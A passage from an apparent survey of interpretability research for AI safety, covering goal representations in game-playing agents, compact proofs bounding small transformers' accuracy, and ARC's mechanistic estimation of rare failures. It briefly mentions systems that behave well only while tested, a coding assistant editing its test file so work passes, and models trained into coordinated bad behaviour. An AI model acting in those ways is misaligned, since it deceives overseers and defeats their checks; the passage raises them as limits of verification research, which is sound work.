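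Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the board. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read the network's plans, but Taufeeque's team could read the plans directly from single channels. A "down" channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the network plans to push a box down. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice shows up as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Some channels hold moves due within about ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

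The team also worked out from the weights how the network makes a plan:

- **Starting.** Weights that read the board activate squares next to the boxes and the targets.
- **Extending.** Other weights copy these activations one square further at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet. Going straight has larger weights than turning.
- **Dropping.** Walls produce negative activations. The same weights spread these back along the path, which erases it and lets another path grow.
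- **Choosing.** Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a path that is slightly stronger soon eliminates its rival.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested each part of this account. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap comes from the larger number of channels, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share by 41.3%.

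They then edited the channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels but only 53.2% with the channels for the agent's own movements, which matter only when it isn't pushing a box. Editing the channels that hold just the next move worked over 99% of the time, but these come right before the output, so that result is weak evidence about planning.

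The tests of how the network drops and chooses paths are more informative, because they check for a specific predicted mistake. In one level, the team changed the negative activations at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a path straight through the wall. Across many cases in 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of a plan from fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative activations also have other uses. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the weights that let "down" and "right" suppress each other left both paths active.

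The account also explained a failure on unfamiliar levels. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. It could solve a zigzag level on boards up to 15 × 15, but no larger. The team saw that the plan's activations faded as the path got longer, so they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend it by 1.2. The network then solved the zigzag on boards up to 25 × 25. (For large boards, they had to replace the network's last stage with a simpler one that reads off the next move.)

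This is the strongest result of the three studies, but it mostly concerns a plan. The evidence about the goal comes from how the network treats path length. Each step in Sokoban lowers the score by 0.1 points, so shorter paths score higher. The network usually takes short paths, but the strength of a path in its channels doesn't depend on length. The network tends to choose short paths because it extends every path at the same speed, so short ones usually connect first.

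If the network selects whichever path connects first, a longer path with a head start should beat a shorter one. The team wrote two unfinished paths into the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left. The network selected the longer one, whose activations were stronger when it reached the target. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one two, the network selected the shorter one. It therefore selects for early connection, which matches the reward only because new paths normally start from nothing. The team call this difference benign, and it is hard to see what harm it could do in ordinary levels, but nobody could have found it by watching the agent take short paths.

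Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained model that searches for ways to achieve an objective. The evidence for the search is good, and the team found the same main structures in four more training runs. The objective is less clear. The team suggests that the path channels work somewhat like an internal estimate of value, but these activations leave out the penalty for each step. The account also doesn't explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan. Twenty-one channels remain unlabelled.

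### Does a network need a separate goal?

One argument that it does is flexibility. A Sokoban network can't store a route for every possible level. It has to work out a route from the targets' positions, so its calculation must treat those positions as a variable and apply the same method to each level. The fact that changing a single activation can redirect the maze agent supports the same conclusion. If capable agents generally work like this, an auditor could look for the part of the network that holds the destination, then read or change it.

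The CoinRun agent shows why searching a network for its goal may fail. A rule such as "move right and avoid whatever is in the way" earns full reward in training without specifying a destination. Someone searching that network would find detectors for buzzsaws and enemies, which the agent needs whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. The Sokoban network's preference for short paths results from how fast paths grow and isn't stored anywhere. A goal can also be divided, as it seems to be in the maze network, which Mini and colleagues describe as having several goals that depend on the situation.

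Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any internal search, and they define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour alone. Their definition compares two explanations of a sequence of moves. One treats the network as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other as a "device" that follows some fixed rule:

probability of the moves if an agent = sum over possible rewards of (prior probability of the reward × probability of the moves given that reward)

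The probability for a device is calculated the same way, by summing over possible rules. If the agent explanation fits better but the system earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, the method gave a system that kept going to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of being an agent, and gave one that got stuck when its starting point changed a 7% probability. The method needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. The method also can't detect a system that behaves well only while it is being tested.

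Both sides seem to be right about different networks, and the difference may come from what varied in training. Sokoban's targets moved from level to level, so the network had to represent where they were. CoinRun's coin never moved relative to the end of the level, so the agent could succeed without tracking it. Hilton and colleagues similarly suggest that understandable features tend to form only when the training examples are varied enough. When they trained on just 100 levels, the features became much harder to interpret, and the agent completed under 65% of new levels, compared with over 99% after training on 100,000. They call the idea highly unproven, and it isn't directly about goals. If it does extend to goals, they will be hardest to find where the training data never separated them from a substitute, which is where an auditor most needs to find them.

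### Why these cases are favourable

The agents in these three studies have between four and nine actions, and their possible goals are things on a screen. The maze and Sokoban networks keep a map-like layout in their activations, so researchers could find the cheese or a planned path by viewing the activations as images. Researchers could also generate new levels at will, and they knew which substitute goal to test. Mini's team, for example, knew about the top right corner before they started.

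Goals are harder to find in a language model, even when the game is simple. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through small grids towards a goal square. A probe could recover a rough map from the model's activations, usually placing the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often had the right goal but an inaccurate map of the grid. However, some of these matches must be due to chance, because there were only four possible moves.

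Arghal and colleagues found the map much harder to change than to read. They patched in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal moved, but patching a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. Patches changed the model's choice of move only when applied to every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal link open.

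The researchers did find a possible substitute goal, but they found it by watching the model's behaviour. In some grids, they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting.

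## Proving a bound on performance from an explanation

Few of the explanations described so far came with a bound on the effect of what they left out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) calculated such bounds for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used their understanding of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, with far less computation than it takes to run the network on every input.

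### The form of the theorem

All the theorems have the same form:

average score over the inputs ≥ b

Whoever states the theorem chooses the inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the answers. Gross and colleagues made all inputs equally likely and scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

Each proof combines a general argument with a computation. The argument shows that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this design, never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The computation runs that calculation on one network's weights to produce b. People need to check the argument only once, but the computation has to run again for every new network. The computation is also by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the computation's arithmetic operations.

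A calculation that always returns zero gives a valid lower bound on the network's accuracy and takes no work, but the bound is useless, or "vacuous". At the other extreme, running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy. A compact proof is much shorter than this brute-force check and still gives a useful bound.

The explanation makes the shortcut possible. If it implies that some part of the network hardly matters, the proof doesn't have to follow that part through every input. But the proof can't simply replace the part with its average, as in mean ablation. It has to assume that the part takes whatever value would do the most damage. A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a lower bound. This is a big advantage over tests such as causal scrubbing, in which an incomplete explanation can score well. (One small gap remains. The argument treats the weights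 as exact numbers, whereas computers round them, and Gross and colleagues left the rounding errors to later work.)

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head and no neurons, and was trained on fewer than 2.5% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Average accuracy over all the inputs was 99.92%.

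The networks all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, and the order of the numbers makes almost no difference. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 30, 41, 40, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest, so 41 has the highest logit. An input like 41, 40, 40, 40 is much closer, since the 41 gets about 53% and the three 40s share 47%. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of inputs contain nothing larger.

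A brute-force proof takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion. The "cubic" proof takes about 2^25, or 34 million, because it uses the fact that an attention head averages what it copies. Suppose the input is 5, 12, 41, 20. The 5 and the 12 might both push the network towards a wrong answer, but since the head averages them, the mixture can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every input of this kind that can be made from the original four numbers, including 5, 5, 41, 20 and 12, 12, 41, 20, it must also be right on the original. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however many numbers the network reads. The proof also assumes that the numbers come in the least favourable order. The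 accuracy it guarantees averages 95.3% across the 151 networks.

Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they have to rely more on the explanation. Because attention to a number rises steadily with its size, the "sub-cubic" proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst effect any of them could have. It skips inputs in which another number comes close to the largest and counts them all as wrong, which greatly lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. A proof that skipped every input with another number one to four below the largest could never guarantee more than 77% accuracy, even for a perfect network.

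| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores simplified to their main pattern | 67.5% | 2^22 |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 31.6% | 2^21 |

The team tried 102 proof strategies. Proofs that used more understanding of the network tended to be shorter, but their bounds tended to be lower because every simplification discards something the network does. Among proofs of the same kind, however, bounds tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The team therefore suggests grading an explanation by the length of the proof based on it and the height of that proof's bound.

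The researchers could run the brute-force proof for at most four numbers. They also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers, where brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof, which relied on an explanation of how the network works, took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. Sampling gave a higher estimate, about 99.5%, but could not rule out a large error with certainty.

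### How harmless noise ruins a bound

Worst-case reasoning gives a weaker bound than necessary when it combines worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's logit when the largest number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, and another part does the opposite, so the two cancel out. A proof that considers each part separately still has to allow for each to subtract 10, a total loss of 20. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by separating out each part's average effect before assuming the worst about the rest. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof would have guaranteed an accuracy of only 34.9%.

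This helps only when there is a pattern to separate out. After researchers remove everything they can explain from a network's weights, what remains often looks like random noise. Such noise can be harmless in practice and still ruin a proof, as a simple invented example shows. Suppose each component adds up 100 numbers, after multiplying each by either 0.1 or −0.1, and each number contains an unexplained error of 1 or −1. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical error in the total is 0.1 × √100 = 1. A proof that doesn't keep track of the signs must assume that every error pushes the same way, which gives 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the outputs of 100 such components then go into another component of the same kind, the same thing happens again:

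| Components passed through | Typical error | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 |

If the right answer's logit is normally 5 higher than the next highest, an error of about 1 in each logit will rarely change the result. But after one component, the upper bound on this error is already too large for a proof.

The same thing happened in the real networks, which multiply four matrices together to calculate attention scores. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the unexplained parts of these matrices could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one changes its score by about 7, so this noise is harmless. But to find the figure of 1.85, the researchers had to multiply the matrices out, which a short proof is supposed to avoid. When they bounded the noise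 in each matrix separately and combined the bounds, they got 43, equivalent to changing the number by about six. Bounding each matrix with less computation gave 2,732, equivalent to a change of nearly 400, although the numbers only go up to 63. With a better shortcut, they could still prove the 31.6% in the table.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, someone could understand everything meaningful in a large network and still have no compact proof about it. One response is to estimate the typical effect of these errors instead of seeking certainty about the worst case.

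### Three accounts of the same networks

Proofs can also help to decide between explanations. The disagreement mentioned earlier, which took a third paper to resolve, was about networks that combine rearrangements. Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, counting the one that leaves them in place, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a collection like this, with its rule for combining members, a group. The numbers from 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 also form a group. The disputed networks had one layer of neurons. Their task was to take any two of the 120 rearrangements and output the single one that has the same result as doing one after the other, so there were 14,400 possible inputs.

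Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks multiply matrices. Three cards can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every rearrangement then rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it alone, and a 2 × 2 matrix can describe each of these movements. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. To score a possible answer, the network would multiply the matrices for the two inputs, then multiply by the matrix that undoes the answer. If the answer is right, the triangle ends up where it began. The score would be the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is 2 in that case, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation, so the right answer scores highest. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case that uses only rotations.

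Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in one network's logits, and that keeping only this part lowered the loss by 70%. But Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They argued that most neurons check whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a set called a coset. One coset contains every rearrangement that moves the card in position 1 to position 3.

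A neuron can use one subtraction to check whether two rearrangements move a card from position 1 to position 3. The first rearrangement moves the card from position 1 to some position, and the second moves whatever is in one particular position to position 3. If those two positions are the same, the card ends up in position 3. The neuron gives the three positions different numbers, say 0, 2 and 4, and subtracts the number for one position from the number for the other. A difference of zero means that the card reaches position 3, and anything else means that it doesn't. Since neurons replace negative numbers with zero, the network needs another neuron that subtracts in the opposite order. With enough of these checks, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

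Stander and colleagues tested this account by making negative numbers positive instead of replacing them with zero. If replacing them with zero loses useful information, this change should help. It reduced the average loss to less than a millionth of its original value. Reversing the sign of one side of the subtraction reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both sides left it at 100%.

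Both accounts therefore had experimental support, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined them in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. In their account, the representation's matrices are present in the weights, but the network uses them to track the corners of the triangle instead of multiplying the matrices together. Each neuron compares the positions of two corners, as in Stander and colleagues' subtraction. The earlier accounts had missed how the neurons fit together. A complete set has a neuron for every pair of corners, and all of them measure the corners' positions along the same direction. For five cards, the simplest version of the triangle is a four-dimensional shape with five corners, which needs 25 neurons. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least 100, which explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned it less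 often.

Wu and colleagues then turned their account into a proof:

1. Use the account to build an idealised version of the trained network.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. Because of its symmetry, the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
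4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

Wu and colleagues did this for 100 networks and built a similar proof from the coset account. Brute force gave an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. The coset proof guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Their own proof guaranteed 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds. Saving a second and a half is no use in itself, but the saving grows with the size of the group, because brute force takes time proportional to the cube of that size and their proof takes time proportional to the square.

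The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but the proof guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks didn't fit their account, because some pairs of corners had no neuron or the neurons measured along different directions. In the 55 networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%. From the failed proofs, the researchers learned which networks they did not yet understand, even though those networks' answers were right.

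The coset account's 0% bound is weaker evidence. Its observation about individual neurons was correct in every network Wu and colleagues examined, but it left many details open, such as which numbers a neuron assigns to the positions, so the proof had to use the worst case for each. Wu and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary, since there is no fixed procedure for turning an informal explanation into a proof. So although a high bound strongly supports an explanation, a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good proof yet.

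Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't describe, and the results again favored that account. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, though failing them could have counted against it.

### Neurons as an integral

The networks that find the largest number have no neurons, which are the hardest part of a transformer to cover in a short proof. Yip and colleagues worked on this problem in networks with constant attention that add modulo 59. They had found that the neurons together approximate an integral, which is the area under a curve. A standard way to estimate such an area is to add up narrow rectangles, and here each neuron provides one rectangle. For a frequency with w = 2πk/59, the exact area, as the angle φ goes once round the circle from −π to π, is

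∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and its output helps determine the height of the curve at that angle. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles cover the area under the curve quite well.

This lets us bound the error without trying any inputs. The relevant part of the curve is never steeper than a slope of 2, so we can bound each rectangle's error using its width and its distance from the neuron's angle. Both depend on the weights and not on a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers all 3,481 inputs.

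Yip and colleagues proved that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the average area, depending on the frequency, but the actual error was only 3% to 5%. Much of the difference arises because the rectangles are too crowded in some places and too sparse in others nearby, so their errors partly cancel, and the researchers knew of no way to prove how much without a lot of computation. The result also bounds the error in only one step of the calculation, so it doesn't guarantee that the network adds correctly.

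### Work on larger models

Nobody has published a compact proof for a large language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs a "gold standard" for evaluating explanations, but note that researchers don't know how to get useful bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that methods based on proof or formal verification still work only on small models.

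Recent work has mostly tried to prove less about a model. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes extracting a transformer's mechanisms one block at a time and attaching a certificate to each, as a compromise between full verification and informal explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches automatically for circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs. The guarantee can also cover patches to the rest of the network, within set limits, which addresses the concern that a circuit's score depends on the choice of ablation.

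*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the models to make claims about their circuits easier to check. An automatic solver then determines whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program on every input in a stated domain. The paper explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that what a researcher observes about attention on one input also holds for nearby inputs. "Nearby" means small numerical changes, so the method doesn't cover replacing one word with another. The paper extends its certificates through up to four layers, but only in a synthetic transformer, and its case study on removing unneeded parts uses a model with 1,218 parameters. Such certificates could make it safer to rely on a particular finding about a model, but they fall far short of bounding the whole model's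 behavior.

### What a proof can't specify

Even with unlimited computation, someone would have to write down what the proof should establish. Gross and colleagues' theorem can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. The specification for "outputs the maximum" is very short. It gives a score of 1 if the output equals the largest input and 0 otherwise.

"Is honest" has no such formula. To score it, we would have to define, in terms of weights and tokens, what the model believes, what its sentences assert and what a reader will take them to mean. A substitute such as agreement with a list of known facts is easy to specify, but it doesn't measure honesty. It would penalize a model that sincerely repeats a common mistake, but not one that hides a fact missing from the list.

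For a coding assistant, "every program passes its tests" is a formal statement, but a valid proof of it could hold for an assistant that edits the test file.

The theorem also requires a list of inputs and their probabilities. This is simple for four numbers, but nobody can write down the probability of everything people will ask a chatbot. Gross and colleagues suggest using a very broad set that includes whatever might come up. For a chatbot, that set would be mostly gibberish, so a good average over it would give little assurance about its answers to real questions. An average also allows for exceptions, so a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy on the four-number task leaves room for nearly 790,000 wrong answers.

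Supporters of "guaranteed safe" AI would respond to the specification problem by specifying acceptable effects on the world, which doesn't require a definition of honesty. Their main proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and others, 2024), which Gross and colleagues cite, calls for a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's effects will stay within the specification. For an AI system that runs a chemical plant, the specification might be that the pressure in a tank never exceeds a certain limit. Engineers could also design the system with the proof in mind, instead of trying to explain a finished network. For example, a coding assistant could supply a proof with each program it writes, and someone could check the proof without knowing anything about the assistant's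 goals.

This is a good answer when people can define the harm and model how it would come about. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the world is, and a proof about the tank is worth little if the model leaves out a faulty valve. The approach is much harder to apply to a chatbot that gives advice, because the chatbot's effects depend on what people believe and do after reading its answers, and nobody has a mathematical model of that accurate enough to support a proof.

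## Estimating behaviour from structure when proof is out of reach

A proof has to allow for the worst case, even if that would require a hundred unrelated errors to all be in the same direction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, instead wants to deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights, and will accept a figure that is probably close in place of a guaranteed bound. ARC calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate.

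### Failures too rare to sample

Random testing is very unlikely to find a failure that happens on one input in a trillion. Someone who understood the mechanism might still calculate the failure rate without seeing a failure.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. An automatic detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10^18. Estimating the three rates separately takes roughly 3 million samples, while estimating the combined rate directly would take about 10^18.

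This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model trained into coordinated bad behaviour might well have conditions like that. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the aim as breaking a model into simple pieces that "can't conspire against you", and warns that analysing one neuron at a time would not achieve this.

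### The matching sampling principle

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untried inputs give the same results as tried ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, and testing 100 of its 2^n possible inputs then gives 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, which gives 100/2^n. Even if the network outputs 1 on every input, the estimator can't return 1 without an explanation of why.

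This sounds like a recipe for doing worse than sampling. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that it need not be. For any network, according to the principle, there is an explanation not much longer than the network's list of weights, and a mechanistic estimator that has this explanation does at least as well as sampling with the same computation. If the computation is enough to run the network N times, then

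average squared error of the estimate ≤ variance of the network's output / N

The right-hand side is the error to expect from N random samples. The left-hand side averages over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation for a single question could simply contain the answer.

The principle rests on the argument that a large enough departure from chance must have a cause. Neyman and colleagues imagine a logic circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. Perhaps the gap arises because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. These cases make the principle plausible but don't prove it, and even if an explanation exists, it may be impossible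 to find. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which another algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training.

### Two ways to grade an estimate

The more practical standard is squared error for a given amount of compute. If a network is 95% accurate, testing it on 10,000 samples will typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of compute should come at least as close. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many similar networks.

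For very rare failures this standard is too easy to meet, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out. If the true rate is one in a trillion, always answering "zero" has a squared error of 10^−24. Estimating the rate from a million samples has a larger expected squared error, about 10^−18, because of the slight chance that one of them fails. In these cases the error therefore has to be small compared with the rate itself, not just smaller than the error from sampling.

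The other measure, surprise accounting, counts how much coincidence an explanation leaves. When the explanation requires a particular result from a yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way, getting that result adds one bit of surprise. A match that had one chance in 2,048 adds 11 bits. The total also includes whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy once the explanation is taken into account.

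Some surprise is acceptable because training selects unusual weights. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks supplies ten bits of selection. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training supplied. That number is hard to measure, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

### Ten parameters, worked through

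In January 2026, ARC released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases for complete understanding. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* works through three of them, which read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second-largest. The same hidden neurons update after every number:

new activations = ReLU(recurrent weights × old activations + input weights × new number)

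ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The smallest network has two neurons and reads two numbers, x and then y, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right:

1. After x, the first neuron holds x if x is positive, and the second holds −x if x is negative.
2. After y, the first neuron holds y − x if that is positive, and the second holds x − y if that is positive.
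3. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the logit for the second position is the reverse.

For x = 0.5 and y = 2, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0, then 1.5 and 0. The logits are 1.5 and −1.5, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network works almost the same way, but its weights are slightly uneven. As long as the same neurons are on, the difference between its logits is

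logit for second position − logit for first position = ax − by

with a and b both positive. The network is right if this is positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. If we plot x across and y upwards, lines from the origin divide the plane into six regions, each with its own a and b.

The network is always right in the four regions away from the diagonal x = y. In one of them, for example, x is positive, y is well below x, and a is larger than b, so ax − by is larger than b(x − y), which is positive.

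The diagonal runs through the other two regions, on opposite sides of the origin. There the network would need a and b to be exactly equal, but they differ by about one part in 2^11, or 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted away from the diagonal by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, and the network is wrong about any input between the two lines. The test numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, so all directions from the origin are equally likely. The error rate is the share of a full turn that these two thin wedges take up:

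2 × (½ × 1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate, and it took a handful of operations instead of tens of thousands of samples.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in the four outer regions | 4 |
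| That a and b agree to one part in 2^11 in the other two regions | 22 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks because the calculation is nearly exact. Training probably had to make a and b almost equal for the network to be this accurate, so it plausibly supplied about 40 bits of selection. On that basis, the Alignment Research Center is fairly comfortable claiming full understanding.

### Where the understanding stops

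Checking every region works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network takes three numbers as input and has four neurons and 32 parameters. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to avoid checking every region separately. The estimate roughly matched sampling, and ARC considers the network "more-or-less" understood, though it is less confident than it was about the first.

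| Parameters | Numbers read | Accuracy | Accuracy of a handmade version | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out what five of them do. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beats it. After 3 and 5, for example, they hold 3 and 2. If the next number is 4, they hold 5 and 0. (Both start from zero, so they ignore negative numbers.)

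Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neuron 6 holds the same gap but leaves out the number just before the latest when finding the largest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. These gaps are useful because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

ARC used this mechanism to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But the handmade network has 22 neurons and keeps a separate maximum for each of the ten numbers it could leave out. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and most of the 11 that ARC didn't explain are densely connected to one another. The formulas for the other five are also approximations, and ARC had no way to calculate how their errors affect the answers. Estimating the trained network's accuracy would require explaining why it is 95.3%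 rather than 99% or 80%, and the five neurons don't determine that.

ARC challenged readers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does. Some posted partial explanations of the network. Keane sorted the neurons into groups, including one of "comparators". When the largest number comes before the second-largest, a different set of comparators switches off for each gap between them. Another reader found that a simple formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, closely fitted the activations of four neurons. Both readers found these patterns partly by watching the network run. For a mechanistic estimate, they would have to derive the patterns from the weights and then work out how often the network answers correctly.

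Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) still described good estimates for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models". Sampling is hard to beat here because 10,000 runs of the 432-parameter network take fewer than 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly.

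### Random networks

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. Every network starts with random weights, so ARC hopes to learn to estimate the behaviour of random networks first and then update the estimate as training changes the weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each step of training as the much harder inductive step.

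*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average outputs of networks made only of layers of neurons, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. The method tracks how the activations are distributed at each layer, without running any inputs. The simplest version tracks each neuron's mean and variance. Suppose two neurons each receive an independent bell-curve input with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If a third neuron adds the first output to −0.5 times the second, its input has a mean of 0.199 and a variance of 0.426. Treating that input as another bell curve gives an average output of 0.372 after ReLU.

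The exact answer is 0.323. The estimate is about 15% too high because the sum of two such outputs isn't shaped like a bell curve. The sum of hundreds of outputs is much closer to a bell curve, so the method suits wide networks. Wu and colleagues correct for much of the remaining difference with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. Higher cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes more computation, but the error then falls faster as networks get wider.

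They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the width, if the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments with ReLU gave similar results. At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

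They also estimated the probability of a rare event, in which an output exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually have included no such event. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million. This is the best direct evidence for ARC's safety argument, although the rare event was only a large output from a random network.

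Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers could in principle train a network to lower them, and so reduce a danger that never appeared in the training data. Wu and colleagues tested this on a harmless task by training a small network to imitate a random one using only mechanistic estimates. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the small network was no longer random once training began.

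### A contest that sampling led

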